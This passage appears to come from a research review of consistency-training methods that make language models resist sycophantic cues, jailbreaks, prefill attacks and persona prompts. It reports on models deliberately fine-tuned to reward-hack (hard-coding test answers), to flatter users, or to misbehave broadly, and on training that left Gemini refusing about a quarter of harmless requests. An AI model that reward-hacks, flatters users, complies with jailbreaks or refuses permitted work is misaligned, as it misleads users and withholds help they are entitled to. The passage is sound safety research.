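Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control's accuracy fell to 61.1%, so the pairs do not seem to be responsible. The harm was clearer on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. This suggests that the model had learned to ignore some text it should have used.

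### Activation consistency training

BCT compares what the model writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare its internal states instead. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each token that every layer updates. These vectors form the residual stream. Activation consistency training (ACT) applies feature matching to them at every layer:

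ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_t,l(altered; θ) − h_t,l(clean; θ_init)‖²

Here h_t,l is the vector for token t after layer l, θ is the current weights, and θ_init is the weights before training. A stop-gradient keeps the clean vectors fixed. Shrinking all the vectors can reduce the penalty in ordinary feature matching, but it does not here because the clean vectors would keep their original size.

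The two prompts differ in length, so the developer has to decide which tokens to compare. Irpan and colleagues first tried comparing all positions, but training became unstable. They then compared only the longest sequence of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the altered prompt begins with "A math expert usually answers B" and continues with the original question, this sequence includes the whole question. If the sentence about the expert comes after the question, the sequence may include only the marker that ends every prompt.

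Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean prompt. They then ran the model on the altered prompt and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and prompt position. With this patching, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching a single layer raised the rate to 65%.

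The 86% figure is close to the best one could expect. The model answers 61% of the clean questions correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it picks the suggested one 13% of the time even without a cue, so the expected maximum is 87%.

After ACT training, the same model avoided the suggestion 64.0% of the time, a gain of 15 points, compared with 37 from patching. The gain may be smaller partly because ACT leaves the cue's tokens unconstrained, so the model can still use them while it writes its response.

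### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. They also included two alternatives. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the clean-prompt response more likely relative to the altered-prompt response. The other was fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier BCT study.

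The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In each cell, the first percentage is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered questions.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | GPT-3.5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
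| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

ACT and BCT had similar effects on sycophancy, and neither consistently beat the other. BCT improved Gemini's score by only 3.2 points. By the same estimate as before, a Gemini model unaffected by the suggestion would avoid it about 97% of the time, so most of the sycophancy remained.

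The source of the target matters. As the last column shows, training Gemini on GPT-3.5's responses cut its accuracy on ordinary questions by almost 24 points. BCT's target is as good as the model's own clean answers.

The jailbreak training set contained only harmful requests that the model refused when unaltered but fulfilled when altered. The next table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on the ClearHarm test set and the share of harmless requests that the model answered on the WildJailbreak test set. These harmless requests are designed to resemble harmful ones.

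| Model | Jailbreaks: before → ACT / BCT | Harmless answered: before → ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 16.9% / 2.1% | 95.2% → 93.3% / 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 13.5% / 3.5% | 93.3% → 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 72.4% / 33.7% | 98.1% → 100% / 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 56.3% / 11.0% | 97.1% → 100% / 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 52.2% / 2.9% | 98.1% → 95.2% / 73.1% |

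BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but on Gemini it also led the model to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. This is likely because every target in the training set was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data well, and the usual protection against collapse was missing. Including harmless requests with the same kinds of added text, and real answers as targets, would discourage blanket refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in suitable data would solve the problem, but did not test it.

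They conclude that ACT had almost no effect on harmless requests. That fits the table, but on XSTest, a second set of harmless prompts, Gemini answered 89.5% before ACT and 81.4% after. Only 86 prompts came from XSTest, so this difference could be due to chance.

The jailbreak results also somewhat weaken the case for self-generated targets. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 73.1% with BCT, but its jailbreak rate was also higher, at 11.2%. Training on responses from a slightly older model may do little damage, although training on those from GPT-3.5 did a lot.

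### Matching attention and MLP states

Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty for each part.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalizes differences in attention weights between the two prompts. Each token's weights in an attention head sum to one, so the penalty can use the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, averaged over heads, tokens and layers. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalizes the cosine distance between the MLP's intermediate activations. Both methods train only small add-on weights in the attention layers. Switching these off restores the original model, which supplies the fixed targets.

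Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced sycophancy on the held-out test to 1.9% of its original level and MLPCT reduced it to 19%, both substantially better than BCT. AttCT also reduced jailbreaks the most, although its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT reduced jailbreaks far more than ACT did, so the ranking of the methods depends on details of the training or the tests.

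Gautam and colleagues also looked at whether training against one problem helps with others. In a frustration test, the user rejects every answer over 20 turns, and a second model scores the responses for signs of distress from 0 to 10. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own response. The results are for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better throughout:

| Training | Sycophancy remaining | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Added compliance from prefill |
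|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training with BCT on jailbreak prompts reduced sycophancy by more than half, even though the training data contained no sycophantic prompts. It did not reduce jailbreaks, although Irpan and colleagues had cut the jailbreak success rate on the same base model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The failure to reduce jailbreaks weakens the claim that the model learned a general resistance to misleading context.

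The last row shows a more serious failure, in which training on frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

The position of the cue limits the internal methods. A language model processes text from left to right, so words inserted into its response cannot affect the states of the prompt tokens before them. This is probably why the internal penalties were close to trivial for prefill attacks. BCT reduced the added compliance to zero. In the frustration test, ACT, AttCT and MLPCT all made the model's distress worse. BCT nearly eliminated the distress, but Gautam and colleagues had edited the clean responses for tone, so the targets were not purely the model's own.

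BCT generalised better on personas. A list of harmless biographical facts can lead a model to answer as the person they describe. Gautam and colleagues trained a model on 200 such prompts about Hitler and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. BCT and MLPCT stopped the model from adopting any of these identities. BCT also preserved the model's good behaviour with harmless figures, but MLPCT did not.

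The three internal methods appear to change the model in related ways. Training with one also lowered the penalties of the other two, but BCT did not lower them as much. On Gemma 3 4B, copying one mid-layer activation from a model trained with one of these methods into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer.

### Training on models that already misbehave

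All of these methods assume that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, removed that assumption. They fine-tuned open models to produce 108 deliberately misaligned ones, each with one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.
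- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow topic, here risky financial advice.
- The spurious correlation links the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews to positive ratings.
- Sycophancy means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Africa and Mani then applied seven methods. Only BCT and ACT train on pairs of clean and altered prompts. The other five generate responses, select or revise them, and fine-tune the model on the results. One keeps the most probable response, another picks the best of several decoding methods, a third keeps answers that agree across formats, a fourth asks the model to revise a draft, and the fifth attaches the model's own score to its response.

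The table shows how often each fault decreased, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. ACT and BCT had 20 runs per fault.

| Fault | All seven methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

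Sycophancy usually increased. The evidence is strong for ACT and for the seven methods together, but BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. Sycophantic responses follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking takes many forms. In support, they report that responses from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But comparing two models on the same prompts does not measure how stable one model is when its prompt changes, which the explanation depends on.

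In a control experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the models on their own most likely responses, without any selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the benefit of the five selection methods may therefore come from self-training alone. Sycophancy barely changed on average (−0.7 points), which suggests that selection or revision caused its increase under those methods. Neither finding explains the results for BCT and ACT, which do not select among responses. BCT reduced reward hacking by 34.4 points more than self-training did.

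For those two methods, Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues to the targets. They say their models were already sycophantic, so the clean responses used as targets were often sycophantic too. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of a pair, because its clean prompt gives the model no opinion to agree with. That prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and only the altered prompt contains a user's wrong answer.

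Another possible explanation is that BCT and ACT damaged the models. Average MMLU accuracy was 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A model this impaired may be unable to exploit a scoring rule or correct a user's arithmetic. However, the accuracy figures are uncertain, because the 482 runs of the other five methods average 52% when grouped by method, but the table by base model, which also covers 482 runs, averages 33%.

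The implementation may also differ from the original BCT. The main text describes fine-tuning on a saved response, but the appendix gives a loss that compares predictions at the shared final tokens of the two prompts. These results are therefore weak evidence about BCT as Chua and colleagues designed it.

Model size also affected the outcome. With the five selection methods, reward hacking increased in all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani did not test BCT or ACT at that size.

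### When the clean answer is wrong

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for these methods in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Gautam and colleagues summarise the paper as treating sycophancy, factual contradictions and failures of reasoning as special cases of inconsistency between inputs. Chua and colleagues also make the practical argument that, when no one can check each step of a model's reasoning, it may still be possible to check whether the reasoning stays the same across prompts.

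Agreement cannot correct the clean answer, though. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with and without a misleading cue:

| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean prompt | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong on the clean prompt | 5 | 15 |

If training makes the model's answer to every altered prompt match its original answer to the clean prompt, accuracy with the cue rises from 50% to 80%. Training corrects 35 answers, makes 5 correct answers wrong and leaves 15 errors unchanged. Further training on the same targets would not raise accuracy above 80%. If users' suggestions were usually correct, training could lower accuracy, because the model would stop benefiting from them.

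A developer can filter the targets, as Irpan and colleagues did when they kept only harmful requests that the model already refused. This works when a good response is easy to recognise. For a hard factual question, filtering out wrong answers requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing for misalignment again afterwards.

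Rate matching, a newer method by Imran and colleagues, matches how often a behaviour occurs rather than whole responses or activations. It addresses the concern that matching entire responses could teach a model to hide a behaviour, and it does not need exact pairs. But if the model already misbehaves too often on clean prompts, matching that rate would preserve the fault.
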